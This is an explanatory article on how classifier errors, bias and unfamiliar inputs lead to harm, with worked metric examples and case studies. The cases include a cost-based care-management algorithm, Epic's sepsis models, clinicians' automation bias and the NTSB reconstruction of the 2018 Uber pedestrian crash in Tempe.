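# Detecting bias and anomalies that lead to unsafe AI behaviour in healthcare and driving

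## What misclassification, bias and anomaly mean

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. In a hospital, the input may be a chest X-ray and the categories "enlarged heart" and "heart of normal size". In a car, it may be part of a camera image, with categories such as "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle". Misclassification means putting an input in the wrong category. Classifiers are now common in places where misclassification can hurt someone. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,247 medical devices that use artificial intelligence, 523 of them within the previous two years.

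Every classifier makes errors. Errors that recur on the same kind of patient or road scene are a particular worry, because the people concerned face them repeatedly while average accuracy still looks good. Bias and anomaly are the main terms used to discuss such errors. Both have several meanings, and people often confuse them.

### From score to answer

Developers build most modern classifiers with machine learning. They collect many examples, give each a label (the answer somebody recorded as correct) and adjust the program until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The labels may be wrong. *Bias by Design?* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) looks for flaws in the data of a Spanish research project on diseases of ageing, and warns that one hospital's diagnostic habits can shape its labels and make them unreliable elsewhere.

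A classifier of this kind usually produces a score, commonly a number between 0 and 1. A higher score means a stronger match with the positive examples, though a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that 80 in 100 patients with that score are ill. People choose a decision threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive, and can move it later without changing the model. The ten X-rays in this table are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

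| X-ray | Score | Heart truly enlarged? | Answer at 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes | enlarged | right |
| B | 0.80 | yes | enlarged | right |
| C | 0.65 | no | enlarged | false alarm |
| D | 0.55 | yes | enlarged | right |
| E | 0.40 | no | normal | right |
| F | 0.30 | yes | normal | miss |
| G | 0.25 | no | normal | right |
| H | 0.20 | no | normal | right |
| I | 0.10 | no | normal | right |
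| J | 0.05 | no | normal | right |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here eight of ten, or 80%. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the model finds, here three of the four enlarged hearts, or 75%, so the miss rate is 25%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the model correctly clears, here five of six, or 83%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the condition, here four of ten, or 40%.

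Lowering the threshold to 0.28 lets the model find all four enlarged hearts but adds a second false alarm, on X-ray E. Raising it to 0.7 removes the false alarms but makes the model miss two of the four. Accuracy is 80% at all three settings, so it doesn't show which kind of mistake a hospital has chosen to accept.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case. Four true cases and six non-cases make 24 pairs. X-rays A and B score above all six non-cases, D above five and F above four, so the true case scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.875. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

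Real figures can be much further apart than these. Bissoto and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest images. Accuracy was 0.87, AUROC 0.86 and specificity 0.94, but sensitivity was only 0.47, so the model missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. These figures imply that about 15% of the images showed the condition, so a program that called every heart normal would be about 85% accurate. If half the images had shown enlarged hearts, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given an accuracy of about 70%. Accuracy therefore changes with the prevalence of the condition, even when the model stays the same. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC do not depend on prevalence, although they can shift if one hospital's cases are harder to recognise than another's.

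A program that finds objects in a scene can be wrong about where an object is as well as what it is. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied one that looks for the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Like the detectors in cars, it outputs a box around each object, a class and a confidence score, and it drops any detection whose confidence falls below a threshold. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough, which is usually measured by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. For example, if both boxes are squares ten units wide and one is two units too far to the right, they share 80 square units and cover 120, a ratio of 0.67. Most researchers accept anything above 0.5. Dario and colleagues required 0.7 because the application was safety-critical, so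 they would count this box as an error.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model misreads 100 of 1,000 X-rays. If the errors are random, it misreads about 10% of every type of image. But suppose that 200 of the X-rays came from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients too ill to move, and that the model misreads 60 of them. The error rate is then 30% on portable X-rays and 5% on the others, though it is still 10% overall. This is a systematic error, one that a model makes repeatedly on inputs that share a trait. The portable X-rays form a subgroup, which is any set of people, objects or scenes with a trait in common.

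"Random" describes how errors spread across cases, not how the model produces its output. Most classifiers return the same output each time they receive the same image, so running one twice corrects nothing. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a guide written for the US government's standards agency, NIST, makes the usual statistical point that random error can distort any single result but balances out on average. This helps when estimating the average heart size of a population, but it helps less in diagnosis, where a false alarm in one patient does not make up for a missed tumour in another.

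Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection*, say that a trait marks a systematic failure if the error rate is much higher among cases that have it than among comparable cases that lack it. They deliberately produced such failures in classifiers of chest X-rays. For one classifier, they arranged the training images so that tubes and other support devices tended to appear in patients without a collapsed lung. The devices became a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence for what the classifier is meant to recognise. For another, they made side views only 2% of the training images that showed an enlarged heart, and for a third, they mislabelled 30% of the frontal images that showed a disease. They kept only the models whose accuracy differed by at least 10% between images with the trait and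 images without it. An auditor who finds such a gap does not yet know which of these problems caused it, and finding the gap takes special methods if nobody recorded the trait.

### The senses of bias

Arias-Duart and colleagues found no standard definition of bias in AI research. Of the four definitions they compared, one describes a distance between prediction and truth, others describe unjustified advantage or favouritism, and one describes the worsening of existing inequalities in a health system.

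In statistics, bias is any systematic deviation from the truth. If a program overestimates the distance to every car ahead by two metres, it has a statistical bias. The error is the same for every car, so no subgroup is worse off than another, but the vehicle may still brake too late.

Lawyers and ethicists usually use "bias" to mean unfair treatment. Schwartz and colleagues explain that US courts distinguish disparate treatment, in which someone is treated worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms a protected group. In hiring, federal guidelines treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 50% of one group and 35% of another, the ratio is 70%, which is below the four-fifths threshold. This test compares selection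 rates between groups and doesn't measure whether individual decisions were correct.

The sense of bias closest to patient safety links errors to the group of people they affect. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA described AI bias as a potential tendency to produce "incorrect results in a systematic, but sometimes unforeseeable way", within all or a subset of the people for whom a device is intended. A subset might be defined by age or sex, for example, but also by the healthcare setting or the input device. *Identifying and Measuring Artificial Intelligence (AI) Bias for Enhancing Health Equity*, a paper by FDA device researchers, uses a different definition from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC: a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups in comparison with others. This definition does not require an error, and it covers objects as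 well as people, so it also fits a detector that overlooks dark vehicles at night.

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a medical system that predicts men are more likely than women to contract a disease, which may be true. If 8% of men and 4% of women have the disease, a model that flags exactly those people treats the sexes differently but makes no mistakes. Making it flag 6% of each sex would treat them alike by that measure, but it would then miss at least a quarter of the men who are ill and wrongly flag at least 2% of all women.

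Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, try to unify the meanings of bias by defining it as the violation of some standard of symmetry. The asymmetry may be between a model's output and the world, between the treatment of one group and another, or between the way a system reasons and an ideal way of reasoning. They point out that a system can have one of these biases without the others, and that some biases are useful, since a learning program with none could not draw any conclusion beyond its examples. They accept that, under so broad a definition, knowing that a system is biased is not enough to judge whether the bias is a problem. They therefore want anyone who calls a system biased to name the standard and explain why violating it is bad in that setting.

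From here on, "bias" alone means a systematic error that affects one subgroup more than others. This is the narrowest of these meanings, and testers can check it against labels, but it leaves out some real injustice. Schwartz and colleagues note that a test comparing how well groups perform may miss some kinds of discrimination against disabled people, because a disability can cause one person to fail an assessment whatever the group average is.

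### Unfamiliar inputs and unexpected errors

An input is anomalous, or out-of-distribution, for a model when it is unlike the model's training data, as a child's X-ray would be for a model trained only on adults' X-rays. A radiologist may call a malformed blood vessel an anomaly because it is unusual in a human body, but a scan of it is an ordinary input for a model trained on thousands of such vessels. Anomalous behaviour is an output that is wrong or erratic, whatever the input was like.

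Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) showed in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that anomaly and misclassification can occur separately. One of their classifiers sorted small photographs of animals and vehicles with 93.7% accuracy on the original test images. When they brightened the images by a factor of two, accuracy fell to 80.4%, and at a factor of four it fell to 37.9%. The images brightened by a factor of two were already unlike the training photographs, yet the classifier still got four in five right. It is also hard to say how bright an image must be to count as anomalous, because the decline in accuracy shows no clear boundary. The classifier also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on, even though no input can be more familiar than a training image.

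They then simulated a perfect anomaly detector, which flags every unfamiliar input and no familiar ones. In some experiments, the unfamiliar images showed things for which the classifier had no category, so it got all of them wrong. Even then, the detector usually missed more than 7% of all errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. The 7% figure comes from small research datasets and isn't an estimate for hospitals or motorways, but a perfect detector would miss errors wherever a model makes mistakes on familiar inputs.

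Dario and colleagues add a boundary, the operational design domain, which engineers specify rather than derive from the data. For an automated driving system, it is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to operate. Aviation regulators have borrowed the idea. When Dario and colleagues compared their 12,212 training images with the range of approach positions and angles specified for the aircraft, only about 64% fell inside it. A model trained on all the images would have learned from thousands that showed situations in which nobody meant to use it. Similarly, a car's detector can be trained on night-time footage when the car is permitted to drive only by day.

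### Where the classifier sits

The harm from a misclassification depends on what happens after it. In medicine, a model scores a scan or patient record, and a threshold turns the score into a flag or a place in a queue. A clinician weighs that against what else they know about the patient and decides whether to treat. The clinician can catch an error, but can also accept advice they should have overruled, a tendency psychologists call automation bias (a bias in people, not in the model). Some products remove the clinician's review. The FDA's glossary of digital health terms describes a spectrum from assistive devices, such as one that shows a radiologist where an abnormality might be, to autonomous devices, such as one that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports itself. The autonomous device can enter a false "normal" in a patient's file without a radiologist seeing the image.

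An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human at the wheel. It senses its surroundings with cameras and often radar or laser sensors. A detector marks the objects around the vehicle and gives each a class. Another program uses the class to help predict where each object will go, because a cyclist, a pedestrian and a parked van move differently. A planner then chooses whether to brake, steer or carry on. All this takes a fraction of a second, with no person in the clinician's role to check the output before the vehicle acts.

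The detector processes the same object in many camera frames, and an error in one frame may be gone in the next. Dario and colleagues describe monitors that detect such errors by looking for labels that change and objects that disappear between frames. Because these monitors only catch inconsistencies, they miss the error when a detector fails to detect the same pedestrian in every frame.

Some newer systems have no separate classification step. Foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of mostly unlabelled data and then adapt to many tasks, can write a paragraph about an X-ray instead of returning a score. If the paragraph wrongly reports no fracture, testers can still count a miss. Advice that is accurate but less complete for some patients than for others is harder to assess. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) therefore defines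 bias in these systems by their behaviour, as systematic differences between groups that no clinical or operational reason justifies. One example is an assistant that words its draft messages to patients differently for certain demographic groups. Regulators have not settled how to test for such bias. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and invited comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

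Some driving models, likewise, learn to steer and brake directly from camera images. Such a model may never output the word "pedestrian", so testers have no category to mark right or wrong and must judge the car's path instead. If the car passes too close to someone, testers can't tell from the steering command alone whether the model failed to detect the person or detected them and left too little room.

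## How a biased medical model leads to harmful care

A medical model's errors can begin when developers choose its target, the quantity it learns to predict. A badly chosen target affects every score the model produces. If an error puts a patient's score on the wrong side of the hospital's threshold and a clinician accepts the result, the patient misses needed care or undergoes unnecessary treatment.

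### Spending as a stand-in for need

Many US health systems run care management programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to help choose who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm that does this. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

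The researchers worked with a large academic hospital to study 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White from 2013 to 2015. They had each patient's risk score, the insurance claims used to calculate it, and the patient's diagnoses, laboratory results and costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. It prompted primary care doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

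The programme was for patients with the greatest health needs, but insurance claims contain no direct measure of need, so the algorithm's makers trained it to predict the next year's medical spending instead. Two equally ill patients can have very different costs. One might see specialists regularly and cost $12,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work, skips appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient as needier.

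Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern between Black and White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a ranking without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

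A check against the algorithm's own target, health spending, would have found almost nothing wrong. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so the score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. The error appears only when someone compares the scores with illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, discrimination, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

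Spending was still a defensible target because the programme aimed partly to reduce costs, insurers record spending accurately, and sicker patients usually cost more. It was also the industry's normal choice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

To find out how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

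PBS reported in *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* that the researchers also retrained the algorithm on patients' biological data, which reduced the bias by 84%. The original algorithm failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with fewer than 8,000 for the retrained version.

All of this happened even though the original algorithm never used race as an input. Tests of newer systems can miss this kind of bias. MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions for language models used in medicine, includes 100 that ask for a prediction of a patient's risk of death or healthcare costs. Its developers changed only the patient's sex, race or ethnicity and counted a model as equitable if its prediction stayed the same. According to UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026), the 16 models tested averaged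 0.11 for race equity, and none scored above 0.5. Those results are poor, but even a good result would not have ruled out the bias Obermeyer and colleagues found. Their algorithm would have scored perfectly on the race questions, because changing a patient's race could not change its output.

### Missed sepsis and false alarms

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages organs. Early treatment saves lives, so a program that detected sepsis before staff did would be valuable. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates a risk score between 0 and 100 for each patient several times an hour.

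*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Only about 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.63.

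Of the 843 patients, 183 did not receive antibiotics in time. An alert could have made the most difference for these patients, but the hospital would have had to investigate about 38 alerts to find each one.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was partly about how to define sepsis. One of the study's authors, quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used billing codes, which he considered an imprecise and not clinically meaningful definition. A billing code records what a hospital charged for and may be a poor indicator of when the patient became ill.

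The timing of the scores was a bigger problem. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used 77,582 stays at the same hospital to measure how well the model performed before clinicians had recognised sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of recognition.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
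|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of recognition | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than random scoring. The model probably did this badly because it used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them, the score went up, so the model seemed to predict something the doctor already knew. Researchers call this label leakage. Part of the fall may also be because hospitals have less information about a patient early in the stay. Either way, the model did worst on patients whose sepsis nobody had yet recognised, who most needed an alert. This is a systematic error, even though what these patients share is not race, sex or age.

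Epic replaced the model in 2022. The new version uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can adjust the model using data from its own past patients. Epic also changed the definition of sepsis used as the model's target to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quoted the company as saying that this definition did not exist when Epic developed the first model.

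Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. They found no major disparities in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed the groups' underlying rates of sepsis.

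The same study shows why a fixed threshold is risky. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed a larger share of its sepsis cases than Emory did. Even at thresholds chosen for each site, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour of care without a blood count, and at Michigan this left out 30% of the sepsis cases.

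An AUROC of 0.9 may also overstate how well the new version works. Researchers usually calculate AUROC using only each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, but a nurse sees one score at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both calculations for the same 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 with only the highest scores and 0.62 with every score.

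By August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the new version, according to Epic's figures. A research letter described in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* found that the original did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A later review of studies by outside researchers put its average AUROC at 0.65. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports Epic's response that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models.

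### What clinicians do with wrong advice

The spending algorithm and the sepsis model both leave the decision to a clinician, so their safety depends partly on whether clinicians notice errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised experiment. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see an explanation with each prediction, an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

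Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they used a standard model with explanations, according to *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary on the patient safety website pslhub. With a biased model it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the fall, even though some of them showed clinicians that the model was relying on an irrelevant cue. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes images that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with the diagnosis.

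Radiologists did even worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which is described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience therefore helped, but it did not fully protect readers from wrong suggestions. These figures do not predict error rates in a clinic, because the experiment used no real product and few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time.

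Studies of other clinicians found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. It also reports that people defer to a program more when its answer is harder to check. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a randomised study in which a language model made suggestions to doctors during the consultation, also found signs of overreliance.

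A trial in real clinics was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with those of doctors who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, so the doctors had probably not copied the chatbot's conclusions wholesale. However, the trial does not show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot had been wrong, because it only compared having a chatbot with not having one.

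Clinicians also ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Teaching doctors to be more suspicious of AI in general could therefore lead them to reject correct advice as well as wrong advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a randomised trial with 72 physicians, set a more precise goal called trust calibration, which means that doctors check advice more closely when it is more likely to be wrong.

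### Does a doctor in the loop make a biased model safe?

People who defend the use of an imperfect model often say that a doctor makes the final decision. For this to make the model safe, four things must be true:

1. A clinician considers the case before the model's error affects the patient.
2. The clinician can tell that the output is wrong.
3. The clinician acts on that judgement.
4. Clinicians correct enough errors to remove most of the harm.

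A doctor can question a false alarm, but when a model misses a patient, there is no alert to prompt a review. On a hospital ward, staff may still catch the problem because they see the patient anyway. Kamran and colleagues found signs of treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis in 84.8% of sepsis cases, so clinicians were often ahead of the model. The care management programme lacked this safeguard, because its doctors received no prompt about patients below the 55th percentile and had no particular reason to consider enrolling them.

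The experiments with biased models and mammograms found that clinicians struggle to recognise a wrong output even when they are looking straight at it. It is harder still to recognise that a model was trained to predict the wrong target. A doctor cannot tell from one patient's risk score that Black patients with that score are, on average, sicker than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues needed records from nearly 50,000 people to find that out.

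The main obstacle to acting on sepsis alerts is the number of false alarms. In the 2021 Michigan study, 88% of alerts were false. At that rate, a busy nurse who dismisses an alert will usually be right, but the same habit leads staff to dismiss some true alerts. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours. Wong and colleagues estimated in 2026 that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but the remaining ones would be no more accurate.

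The best evidence on whether doctors correct enough errors comes from the spending algorithm, because Obermeyer and colleagues knew which patients had enrolled. Black patients made up 19.2% of that group. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from each level of risk score, the figure would have been 18.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable. If it had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level, the figure would have been 26.9%. Enrolment depended on administrative rules, such as where a patient received primary care, as well as on doctors. But any correction doctors made was small compared with the effect of selecting patients by predicted chronic conditions.

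The claim is therefore not true in general. A clinician can be a safeguard when they examine the patient independently, have time to do so and receive few enough alerts to take each one seriously. A hospital that relies on this safeguard needs to check that these conditions hold, which it can do by giving its own staff some cases with wrong advice.

### Recorded harm and inferred harm

These studies recorded only the early steps between a model's error and a patient's injury, and the later steps are inferred. None of them followed a patient from an error to an injury that it caused.

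In the spending study, the unequal scores and the enrolment figures come from hospital records. The damage to health is an inference, but a reasonable one because health systems widely regard the programmes as effective. Using other research on the link between diabetes severity and mortality, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the difference in severity between Black and White patients with the same score corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality. This figure describes how much sicker the Black patients were, not how many deaths the algorithm caused.

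The model in the 2021 sepsis study missed 1,709 cases, but many of those patients may have received prompt treatment because a doctor or nurse noticed that they were ill. To find out whether the model changed what happened to patients, researchers would have to compare hospitals or wards that used it with similar ones that did not, ideally chosen at random. The experiments by Jabbour and colleagues and by Dratsch and colleagues randomised or controlled the advice, so they are strong evidence that wrong advice causes wrong diagnoses. But they measured answers on test cases, which did not affect anyone's treatment.

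The most direct evidence on patient outcomes favours Epic's sepsis model. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared 86,884 patient encounters before one health system switched on the model with 14,254 afterwards. Mortality was 1.21% after the switch, while a statistical model built on the earlier patients predicted 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted, at 43.5% instead of 47.0%, which suggests that the alerts did not cause widespread unnecessary treatment. However, the study was not randomised, and the later period covered only late August to late December 2024. The rate of sepsis was also lower in those months, so something other than the alerts may have changed.

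Hospital records can also hide harm altogether. In the 2026 study of the new sepsis model, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If both the model and the staff missed a patient's sepsis, the patient was recorded as not having it, and the model's failure to raise an alert was counted as correct.

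## How a misread road scene leads to a dangerous manoeuvre

Unlike the medical researchers, crash investigators can sometimes trace an error to an injury, because automated driving systems log what their sensors detect and how their software responds. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the vehicle's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

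### Tempe, second by second

The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its automated driving system was still in development, so an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Just before 10 p.m., the SUV was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a dry road with working street lights. The woman was crossing from the SUV's left, pushing a bicycle, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

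The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. This is how it labelled the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | staying still | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | staying still | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the SUV's left | none |
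| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between staying still and the left lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | staying still | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the SUV's left | none |
| 1.5 | other | staying still, partly in the SUV's lane | plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's path | one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's path | alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |

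The SUV hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed by a few miles per hour, but only for a right turn at the next junction.

The system detected the woman early enough to stop. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. From 44.6 mph, or about 20 metres per second, the SUV would have needed roughly 42 metres to stop, including 26 while the braking built up. It was still about 50 metres away when the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. By this rough calculation, it could have stopped even then if the brakes had begun to respond within 0.4 seconds.

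### How each new label erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, the record of where it had been, and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, because that label gave no basis for predicting where the object was heading. The software treated such an object as static and ignored it as a possible obstacle unless it was already directly in the SUV's path.

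Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. A single position gives no speed or direction, so immediately after most of the changes the software predicted that the woman would stay where she was. If the label lasted a little longer, the software used the lane goal to predict that she would travel alongside the SUV in the next lane, and neither prediction allowed for a person walking across the road.

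The system tracked the woman for more than five seconds, but it kept discarding her earlier positions and starting again from a single one. A few seconds of history would have made her direction obvious. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person moves 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which is easy to mistake for measurement noise, but 4.2 metres in three seconds, slightly more than the width of a lane on that road.

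The label "bicycle" was partly right, since she was pushing one, but it came with the assumption that she would move along the lane, as bicycles normally do. A correct label would not have solved the problem immediately either, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could predict a crossing only from their observed speed, and only if it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians. According to the NTSB, the system never labelled her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for jaywalking.

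### The last chances to avoid the crash

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the woman was partly in the SUV's lane and the software again labelled her "other". It planned to steer to the right of her, which would have worked if she had been standing still, but she was walking to the right. Three tenths of a second later she was blocking that route, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed.

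Uber's software treated this as an emergency, which triggered a one-second delay called "action suppression". During the delay, it held off braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, unless the operator took control first. It did not warn the operator when the delay began.

Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the vehicle brake or swerve violently for no reason, which is dangerous. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. These figures do not show that sudden braking caused any of the collisions, but they explain why engineers might want to avoid it. Adding the delay was like raising a classifier's decision threshold, which reduces false alarms but increases the risk of a miss, in this case failing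 to brake for a person.

By the end of that one second, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact.

Removing the delay might not have helped much by itself. The SUV was about 22 metres away when the delay began. Steady braking at 7 metres per second squared from that point would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But with Uber's cap on how quickly braking could build up, the SUV would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. Uber would also have had to change that cap for the SUV to stop in time or brake usefully at that stage.

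The operator was supposed to make up for these limits. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and video from inside the SUV shows that she looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. Over the whole trip, she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the SUV was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

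It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. This differs slightly from the automation bias of the clinicians who accepted wrong advice, because the operator was not looking at the road. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had also removed the second employee who used to ride in each vehicle, and rarely checked the recordings of operators' behaviour.

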